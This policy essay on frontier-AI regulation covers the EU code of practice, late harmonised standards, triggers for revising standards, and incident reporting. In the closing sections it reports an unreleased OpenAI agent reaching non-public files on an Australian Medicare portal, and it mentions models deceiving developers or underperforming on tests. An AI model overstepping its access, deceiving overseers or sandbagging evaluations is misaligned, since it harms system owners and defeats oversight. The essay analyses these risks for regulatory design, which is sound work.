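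The chapter goes further than New York's RAISE Act, which requires a developer to explain its decision to release a model but doesn't commit it to withholding one. The chapter still doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria, so one company could stop at a tier that another treats as safe. The chapter's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best. The chapter often requires the "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice, but nobody has defined what that means for a particular test.

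In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That was down from the 26 counted in August 2025 by Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, as Khayat recounts, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

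Signing the code changes how a company proves compliance, but not its duties under the Act. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. Other providers must report their measures and explain why they are enough, for example by comparing them with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and model access. A company that signs only some chapters gets the easier route only for those, and any signatory can withdraw at any time. If the AI Office revises the code, signatories decide whether to sign the new version.

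The code protects companies less than many summaries suggest. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could find that a company followed the code and still broke the Act. This is sensible for a first standard because it gives companies a practical route to compliance without tying the regulator to tests that may prove inadequate. The Commission promised not to penalise signatories for incomplete implementation in the year before its enforcement powers began.

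### Late standards for high-risk systems

The EU's harmonised standards under the AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and not frontier models as such. Their delay did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, but it is a good example of what happens when a law depends on standards that nobody has written.

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. Two recognised European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once a standard is ready, the European Commission checks it against the law and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, so an authority has to prove that they broke the law. The Commission says that codes of practice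 don't confer this presumption.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but its aims and definitions did not match the Act's requirements, so the committee had to write a new one.

*Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee circulated by the Council of the EU, gives the timetable. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. A second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month in which the duties on most high-risk systems were due to start. Meeting that deadline would still have left companies no time to adapt. The presentation attributes the delay to the technical difficulty, the time it takes to reach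 consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation went well, the bodies would skip the final formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

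The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. The others are further behind. A standards catalogue lists CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, for publication in January 2027 and *prEN 18229-1*, on logging and human oversight, for the end of May 2027.

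By then legislators had postponed the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started. It moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the preamble attributes the postponement to both late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

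Under the Act, the duties could take effect before the standards were finished. Companies may comply by other means, and Article 41 of the Act as enacted lets the Commission write common specifications when the standards bodies miss a deadline. In practice, legislators were unwilling to enforce broad requirements without an agreed way to meet them, so an unelected committee strongly influenced when the law took effect, though it had no legal power to postpone it.

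The Omnibus sets fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards appear. This design is better because companies that help write the standards would otherwise gain time by writing slowly. But a fixed date is credible only if there is something usable by then. A legislature can set a short list of minimum requirements that apply from the start, and require the regulator to publish an interim method if the committee is late. The general-purpose duties took effect on schedule partly because the code, published three weeks earlier, supplied such a method.

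### Influence, access and paperwork

Dickinson's concern that large companies will write the rules applies strongly to technical standards, because those companies can afford to send people to years of meetings. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that industry's role in setting standards, and the discretion those standards leave to providers, could weaken the limits on AI agents. The emergency measures of October 2025 add to this concern because a small group of established participants drafts the text, and public objections may not change the first edition.

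Standards bodies reply that they need companies' knowledge and include other interests. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to the quality-management standard from the start. Commission officials attend meetings as observers. The EU has provided over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts, an average of less than €8,000 each. These measures let outsiders take part, but they don't show how often their views prevail. Publishing who proposed each change and what the committee did with it would show this.

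The code's process was better protected from industry influence, because independent experts wrote the text and companies could only comment. Industry still lobbied, and in April 2025 European digital associations called for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" code in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. Companies also have leverage over a voluntary code, whoever drafts it, because the code is of little use if no major developer signs. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the experts didn't simply write what companies wanted, but it doesn't show how much they conceded to persuade the others.

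Public access is a weaker point. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the seven main draft standards for high-risk systems were still confidential in early 2026. The German standards body, DIN (2026), sells the draft of the seventh from €149.80, while the code is free to download. At that price, all seven standards would cost more than €1,000, which would matter to a volunteer group or a local journalist but hardly to a large company.

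A person affected by a system's decision about credit or a job should be able to read the standards that the system is supposed to meet. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest can require the Commission to disclose them. Anyone can comment through a national standards organisation during the consultation, but the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission on 27 November to make the drafting itself more open. The standards bodies depend partly on sales, but paying them from public funds for standards with legal effect would remove the need to sell those standards.

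A more technical objection is that the AI Act borrows its method from product safety. A manufacturer tests a lift, shows that it conforms and sells it, and the lift then stays much the same. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this method fits AI agents badly, because agents act and adapt over long periods and their risks change after release. An agent that passed its tests in March may have new tools and a long memory of past tasks by June.

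The code deals with much of this for general-purpose models. A signatory must update its report when more training, new tools or extra computation materially changes what a model can do. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before offering the changed model. Drafters of high-risk standards have a harder problem with systems that change as they run. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That may be the right result for a system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. A standard that certified such an agent from one test before sale would be worse than no standard.

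Finally, a company can meet a standard and still sell a dangerous model. This risk is greatest with standards about management, such as the first harmonised standard, which covers an organisation's procedures. A company with excellent procedures can still reach a wrong conclusion about its model. CEN and CENELEC respond that such a standard turns legal duties into processes that others can verify. This helps because an inspector can't examine decisions that a company never recorded.

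Drafters can discourage empty paperwork by asking for things that are difficult to write without doing the work. The code requires signatories to send the AI Office their relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. They must also state in advance what would make them stop judging the risk acceptable. The code would be stronger if it always required enough code and data for the office to repeat a test. The Future of Life Institute text mentions this only as one possible way to show that results are reproducible.

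## Revising standards on schedule and after surprises

Any first standard for frontier AI will contain errors, and new research will expose some of them before the standard is due for review. The EU's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, expected in January 2027, is an early example. Nannini and colleagues report that security researchers have surveyed the known attacks on AI agents and ranked the main threats. This work came too late for the drafting cycle, and the working documents of January 2026 did not reflect it. Unless the drafters revise the text, a company could follow the finished standard exactly and still leave its agents open to attacks that researchers have already described.

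### What a revision procedure contains

A standard should include the procedure for replacing it, and that procedure can be short. The examples below are for a hypothetical standard on testing what models can do in cyberattacks.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Which text applied on a given date | Version 1.2, with evidence up to 1 March |
| Responsible body | Who must act, and on whose advice | The regulator decides; a technical institute advises |
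| Evidence file | Why each requirement exists | Test results, incident reports, dissenting opinions |
| Scheduled review | The latest date for a full reconsideration | Every 12 months |
| Review triggers | What brings the review forward | A model completes an attack that no earlier model could |
| Emergency amendment | How to change one requirement within days | Takes effect at once and lapses after 90 days unless confirmed |
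| Transition period | How long companies may use the old version | Six months |
| Test of the change | Whether the revision achieved its aim | Two teams try the new tests on models with known abilities |

The version number matters most when a law refers to a standard that someone else writes. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that hundreds of federal workplace safety requirements cite or draw on about 200 industry standards. The law does not expressly require the government to keep these requirements up to date, and most have not changed since the government adopted them. An AI law that names a dated edition could also become outdated. Naming "the latest edition" would instead let the standards body change the legal requirements. A regulator could avoid both problems by deciding within a fixed period, say 60 days, whether to adopt each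 new edition.

The evidence file makes later revisions easier. Suppose a standard requires ten attempts at each test because results from five attempts varied too much. If the file records that reason, a reviewer can check whether it still holds. Without the file, the reviewer has to repeat the original study or leave the number unchanged.

### Planned adaptive regulation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen studied how American agencies update their rules, mostly those on health, safety and the environment. They count a programme as planned adaptation if the government commits in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and organises new evidence for that review. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a 2016 conference, calls the approach planned adaptive regulation.

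The survey found 32 federal initiatives to review existing rules, and only five qualified. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without collecting new facts. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

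The five programmes that qualified cover air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition. In all five, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also note that outsiders, usually Congress, imposed the arrangement on the agencies. For particulate air pollution, Congress also funded a ten-year research programme for the coming reviews. Nutrition standards had no such protection, and after their core funding ended in 1995, reviews that had taken place about every five years became occasional.

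Besides setting a review date, an AI law should therefore name the institute that will collect the evidence, fund that work, and let the institute publish its advice before the regulator decides.

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser apply similar thinking to AI. They reject the choice between acting now with poor rules and waiting for certainty, because it assumes that a government gets only one attempt. In the early days of steam trains, authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. AI regulators may be making a similar mistake, so Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want them to keep gathering evidence and adjusting a rule for as long as it is in force. They argue persuasively that rules should be open to revision, but they don't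 describe the procedures or institutions this would require. They also admit that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability.

### Why a calendar is not enough

If a measured capability doubles every $d$ months, the growth between reviews that are $R$ months apart is

$$G = 2^{R/d}$$

METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. With $d = 4$, the length of tasks that models can complete grows 64-fold between reviews held every two years, 8-fold between annual reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. These multiples don't measure the danger that models pose.

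Quarterly reviews would keep standards more current than annual ones, but the time each revision takes limits the gain. If reviews start every $R$ months and each revision takes $L$ months, the evidence behind a version is $R + L$ months old when the next one replaces it. With annual reviews and six-month revisions, that is 18 months, enough for capability to grow almost 23-fold. Quarterly reviews with six-month revisions reduce the evidence's age to nine months and the growth to almost fivefold. Even with continuous review, capability would grow about 2.8-fold during the six-month revision.

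Frequent reviews also waste effort in quiet periods. A quarterly schedule requires four reviews a year whether or not anything has happened. An annual schedule requires only one, but if a surprise occurs at a random time, the next review is six months away on average. Review triggers address both problems by starting a review when the evidence changes. Scheduled reviews are still necessary for slow changes and for surprises that the triggers miss.

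### A sample trigger for cyber capability

A usable trigger has to specify what counts, who measures it and what must happen next. For the imaginary standard, it might read:

> The Institute must notify the Regulator within five working days if:
>
> (a) a model succeeds in at least three of ten attempts at a reference intrusion exercise that no model had passed when the current version took effect;
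>
> (b) the length of cyber task that the best tested model completes 80% of the time has quadrupled since the current version's evidence date;
>
> (c) the best tested model succeeds on more than 90% of the reference tasks; or
>
> (d) reliable evidence shows that a model gained unauthorised access to a computer system outside its test environment.
>
> Within 45 days of the notice, the Regulator must amend the standard or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged.

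The three-in-ten rule in (a) reduces false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 10% would meet the threshold by luck in about 7% of ten-attempt trials, while a model with a 50% rate would meet it in about 95%. But if attackers can try repeatedly without being caught, a 10% success rate may be dangerous. The Regulator could then require only one success in ten attempts, which the 10% model would achieve in about 65% of trials.

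Condition (b) adjusts to the pace of progress. It triggers a review after eight months if the doubling time is four months, and after two years if the doubling time is one year. If progress stops, it never triggers one. It fails if the tasks become too easy to distinguish the best models, as has happened with METR's measure above 16 hours. Condition (c) makes that a reason for review.

A developer could train a model to underperform on the exercises, but condition (d) does not depend on a test score. An OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026 would have met this condition once the Institute had reliable evidence of the entry.

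Leicht objects that such conditions will be either too vague or easy to game. This objection is weaker here than it would be against a rule that automatically banned a model, because the trigger only requires the Regulator to make a decision. A false alarm takes up some weeks of the Regulator's staff time, and if a developer games the test, the scheduled review still takes place. But the trigger would achieve little if the Regulator could publish a one-line refusal, so a court should be able to check whether the Regulator's reasons address the evidence.

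### What the EU's rules provide

As enacted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider changes to the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also evaluate the Act's system of supervision by August 2028 and the Act as a whole by August 2029, and repeat both evaluations every four years. The yearly review does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so the first compulsory evaluation of those duties may come three years after the Commission gained the power to enforce them. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in those three years.

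Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) compares eight EU digital laws on 14 features that help a law adapt. In all eight, only the Commission can begin a revision. National authorities may be the first to see a new harm, but they can only advise. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society force a review when evidence crosses a threshold fixed in advance.

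He overstates his case in two places. He writes that under Article 112 the Commission "may" propose amendments, but the wording is "shall, if necessary", which still leaves the Commission to judge what is necessary. He also writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act's list but cannot remove them. Article 7(3) allows removal if a use no longer poses significant risks and the overall level of protection does not fall.

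His main criticism still holds despite these corrections. Letting many bodies amend the rules would be chaotic, but they could have a right to a reasoned answer when they propose a change. American law has had a version of this since 1946, when the Administrative Procedure Act let interested parties petition for a change to a rule and required agencies to explain any refusal to consider it.

The AI Office is due to review the code of practice for general-purpose models at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than 2027. Companies that sign the code must reassess their safety frameworks every year, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident or near miss. The AI Office has no comparable obligation to reopen the code early in response to a measurement or event.

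The largest revision of 2026, the Digital Omnibus, took place outside these review clauses. It took effect just over eight months after the Commission proposed it, so EU institutions can change the Act quickly when a deadline is close and enough governments agree. This is only somewhat reassuring, because they mainly agreed to postpone duties. The planned review of the systemic-risk threshold, on which governments disagree, has produced no change.

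### Workplace chemicals

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a chemical may be in the air that American workers breathe. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) reports limits for about 470 substances, although companies were making or importing more than 7,600 chemicals in large quantities. OSHA set most of the limits in 1971, and most came from values that a professional association had recommended in 1968. OSHA acknowledges that many are outdated and do not protect workers adequately.

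OSHA tried to fix the list in a single rule in 1989. It considered 428 substances, and according to OSHA (1993) it lowered 212 limits, set 164 new ones, left 51 unchanged and raised one. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992. OSHA had analysed the risks and costs, but the court found that it had not shown in enough detail that each limit would remove a significant risk and was feasible in every industry that used the chemical.

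GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The quickest was the 1989 update that the court later threw out. Congress or a court set time frames for nine of the standards, and these took about 55 months. The deadlines probably helped, but they cannot explain the whole difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedure.

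For AI, the legal test for revising standards matters as much as the timetable. If a statute required separate proof for every test and every type of company, a regulator could not update a set of evaluations together. The regulator should only have to show that the revised set as a whole detects dangerous capabilities better at a reasonable cost. The statute should also require periodic review, which OSHA's does not.

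Emergency powers can fail for similar reasons. OSHA may issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face grave danger, but it issued none between 1983 and 2012 because it found the necessary evidence hard to assemble. It used the power again during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Supreme Court blocked its vaccination-or-testing rule for large employers in January 2022. An AI statute would need to require only as much evidence as a regulator can gather within days, and to limit the power to narrow changes, such as suspending a test that has proved worthless.

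### Air quality

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years, with the first reviews due by the end of 1980. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that the agency had updated one standard on time, finished two other reviews four years late and was still working on the remaining three. McCray and colleagues add that the agency began several later reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* finds that the agency missed 84% of more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines of all kinds, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute campaigns against regulation, but its result is consistent with the other evidence.

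The deadlines were still useful. Reviews led the agency to shift its attention from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5, as research showed that smaller particles did more harm. EPA officials told GAO that having to review standards regularly had helped their work. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit called the five-year duty an "action-forcing device" in *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

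A regulator can also meet its timetable by cutting back on evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) reports that when the EPA announced ways to speed up reviews in 2018, it also disbanded a scientific panel that had advised its staff. The agency finished its review of particles in December 2020 and kept the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, although its remaining advisory committee had not agreed on whether to do so.

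The Act also lets the agency revise a limit early. The EPA reopened the decision in June 2021 and prepared a supplement on recent studies instead of a completely new assessment. This time the advisory committee agreed unanimously that the limit was too high. The agency lowered it to 9 in March 2024, so even this shorter route took 33 months.

Opponents of the EPA's 2024 fine particulate standard argued in court that an early revision needed the same thorough review as a scheduled one. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a full review each time would stop the agency "from responding promptly to changes in the relevant science" (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). An AI law should say expressly that an early revision can be limited to what triggered it. If the trigger concerns one cyber test, the regulator should have to examine only that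 test, not every evaluation in the standard.

### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes cybersecurity standards for the American power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a specific problem. Approved standards are binding, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

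FERC approved the first set in January 2008 and the sixth in January 2016. Companies never had to follow version 4, because FERC approved version 5 before version 4 took effect and let them move directly from version 3 to version 5. Most of version 5 took effect in July 2016, about 31 months after its approval, so version 3, which dated from 2010, remained in force for almost six years. The number of versions is a poor measure of how current a rule is, since companies follow the one in force.

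Grid standards have also been revised after a surprise. In April 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers with rifle fire at the Metcalf substation in California. In March 2014, FERC ordered a standard on physical security and gave NERC, the industry drafting body, 90 days to write it. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. With the power to set a deadline, FERC got a text in less than three months, but it had taken 11 months to give the order. A preset trigger for revision could have shortened that delay.

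This division of work would suit AI standards that need companies' technical knowledge. Companies could help write the standards, but a public authority would decide when companies had to revisit them and whether the result was good enough.

### Aircraft

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive that names the affected aircraft, the defect, the required action and the deadline. It issues several hundred a year, and in an emergency it can act before asking for public comments. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until operators had inspected them.

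A quick revision after an accident is not enough if the correction is weak. Nine days after a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if a faulty sensor caused the flight-control system to push the nose down. The directive left the software unchanged. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

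An emergency amendment to an AI standard should state its intended result and a date for checking it. If a regulator requires a new filter after a model helps with a cyberattack, testers should try to get past the filter within days. If they succeed, the regulator should make the amendment stricter.

Aviation also separates investigation from regulation. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975, after a dispute over the FAA's response to failing cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft. McCray and colleagues report that the board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport and that the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

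Some of the FAA's success depends on conditions that AI lacks. The agency knows which aircraft exist and who operates them, and it can ground them. A regulator can require a company to change a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. For such models, the standard has to be up to date before release, because a later directive would reach only some of the copies.

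### When a revision loosens the rules

A revision procedure can weaken rules as well as tighten them. Clean Air Act reviews have relaxed some limits, and weakening a rule is sometimes right. The important questions are why the rule is changing and who has to accept the change.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, Anthropic once pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more capable model. A 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also strengthened some of Anthropic's disclosure by adding regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

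Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do research at the frontier. It also found that capability thresholds were harder to apply than expected, because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. The government action it had hoped for had not come either.

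Critics replied that competition is exactly the pressure a pause pledge should withstand. The old thresholds had provided a clear point for raising an alarm. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, called the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, and a company cannot solve that problem alone. But it dropped the pledge mainly because it changed its mind about what a pause would achieve, not because of evidence that its models had become safer. An evidence file should record these two kinds of reason separately, because they call for different responses. A regulator can relax a requirement for everyone if the risk is lower than expected. But if companies find that adopting a safeguard alone would put them at too great a disadvantage, that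 is a reason to require it of all of them.

Public regulators also change direction, but the law makes it harder for them. In 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked the court to cancel the 2024 soot limit, which would have let the agency avoid writing a new rule and taking public comment. The court refused. The agency can still try to change the limit through the ordinary procedure, and the lawyer Brittany Pemberton noted in comments to Law360, published by Bracewell (2026), that the ruling also lets it use the shorter early review. A statute that makes rules slower to relax than to tighten would reduce the risk of such reversals. It could also require the technical institute to publish an opinion before a regulator weakens a requirement.

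### What changing rules costs

Companies have a serious objection to repeated revisions because each one takes staff time and the expectation of more can discourage investment. McCray and colleagues suggest that firms may even prefer a poor but stable rule to one whose changes disrupt their plans, and point out that a rule is harder to enforce when everyone expects it to change soon.

Morgan and his colleagues met this objection when they proposed rules for storing carbon dioxide underground (Morgan 2014). A standing scientific committee would gather experience from around the world, and the EPA would revise its standard every eight years as needed. An industry group was alarmed and asked for certainty. It accepted the plan once Morgan's group explained that revisions would change the general framework but not existing operating licences, unless there was a major risk.

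AI developers could have similar protection. A model already in testing could finish under the old standard, and models on the market could have six months to meet the new one. The exception for major risks would need to be broader than the one for a storage site, because a model can become more dangerous after release when users connect it to new tools.

Changing standards also threatens long-term investments less in frontier AI than in infrastructure. A storage site or power station operates for decades, so a new requirement can undermine the financial case for having built it. Frontier developers replace their models within months and have to test each new one anyway. Their longest-lasting investments are data centres, which remain useful after a cyber test changes. A revision can still be expensive if it delays a release, so the regulator should announce ordinary changes on fixed dates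 and combine small ones.

A simple model gives a sense of how often to revise. Let each revision cost all companies together $K$, and suppose the monthly harm from an outdated rule starts at zero and rises by $a$ every month. With $R$ months between revisions, the average monthly cost is

$$\frac{K}{R} + \frac{aR}{2}$$

This is lowest when $R = \sqrt{2K/a}$. If a revision costs \$20 million and the monthly harm rises by \$0.5 million each month, the best interval is about nine months. If the revision costs four times as much, the interval only doubles, to about 18 months. These amounts are invented, and nobody can yet measure $a$ for frontier AI, but the formula shows that cheaper revisions should be more frequent. Machine-readable rules, clear lists of changes and limits on how much a single trigger reopens would all lower the cost of each revision.

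Regulators also need money to revise standards. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets for writing new rules were already stretched and that they could not afford to re-examine old ones. A legislature that requires yearly reviews without funding them can expect regulators to miss deadlines, as the EPA did.

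## Getting the information that regulators need

Regulators need to know when something unexpected happens so they can revise standards, and they need evidence of a breach before they can penalise it. Developers hold most of this information, such as test results, logs of their agents' actions, and knowledge of how they use unreleased models internally. A law can help regulators get it through published company documents, confidential filings, incident reports, whistleblowers and direct access to models.

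### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in June 2025, in the report Governor Newsom had commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's SB 53, explains the reasoning. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and the accumulated evidence should help legislators decide what to regulate next.

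The checks in SB 53 are weak. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator, but they removed it before the final text, according to CSIS. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. It also stresses that early choices about how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident information will affect how the state manages risk for years. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI,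 so the contributors know the subject well, but some now have a stake in how the law works.

Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom's advisers recommended that the state set baseline standards, widen incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If adopted, these recommendations would mean regulators had to take much less on trust.

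### What companies write about themselves

A published framework shows regulators what a company has promised, and a transparency report shows what the company found before releasing a particular model. Regulators can also compare reports over time. If a company tested whether three models could help with cyberattacks but left that test out for the fourth, an official can ask why. But the company chooses what to summarise, and it has no duty to publish a transparency report on a model it never releases.

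Detailed frameworks are much easier to check than vague ones. If a company promises to run a trial with 200 people in each group, a regulator can easily check its records to see whether it did, but "We test our models for biological risk" is almost impossible to disprove. But SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer would choose the vaguer wording. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring certain details, such as sample sizes and the results that would stop a release, and by letting companies file sensitive details confidentially.

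SB 53 also covers some of what happens before release. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the statute, which requires this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The summary might describe the risk that a model that writes most of the company's code will insert a hidden flaw.

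Officials learn early from these filings about dangers that customers cannot see, but the filings contain the company's conclusions and not necessarily the data behind them. A quarterly schedule also suits slow changes better than sudden ones, because a company that discovers a problem the day after filing may not mention it in a summary for another three months.

### The Medicare portal

A 2026 incident in Australia showed how much can depend on a developer's decision to report. An unreleased OpenAI model, acting as an agent, reached non-public files in a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent did not access personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives most of the dates before November.

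| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access to the non-public statistics |
| August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a publicly available government address |
| September | The government commissions a rapid review and makes the incident public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |
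| 10 November | The government publishes the review's 18 recommendations and accepts them all |

The email went to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, but OpenAI had not yet formally told the government.

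OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Australia therefore depended on the company to find and disclose the incident.

Of the 84 days between the access and the notice, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 to discover the incident and the remaining 10 to 40 to report it. These are ranges because OpenAI has disclosed only the month of discovery. At least half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, cannot shorten that part.

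Such a deadline can reward a company for not looking for incidents. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. A less careful company could skip the search, save the money and have nothing to report. A law should therefore require developers to keep logs, monitor their agents and search for related cases after an incident.

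Better monitoring seems to have helped OpenAI, though the evidence is a single case reported while Parliament was watching closely. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training and had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

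### Which law would have forced earlier notice

Probably none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. They differ in their deadlines but, more importantly, in which events they cover and who receives the report.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Would it have covered the Medicare access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Probably not |
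| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State | No; not yet in force |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | Uncertain |
| Australian law | None for AI developers | None | No |

SB 53 was in force, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, and loss of control of a model if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody died or was injured in the Medicare case. The deception category might apply if the agent misled OpenAI, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

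The EU's rules come closer to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed the EU's code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a lawyer could argue that the duty to report did not apply because the model was unreleased and the portal was outside Europe. Even if the duty did apply, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the code does not oblige OpenAI to tell Australia as well.

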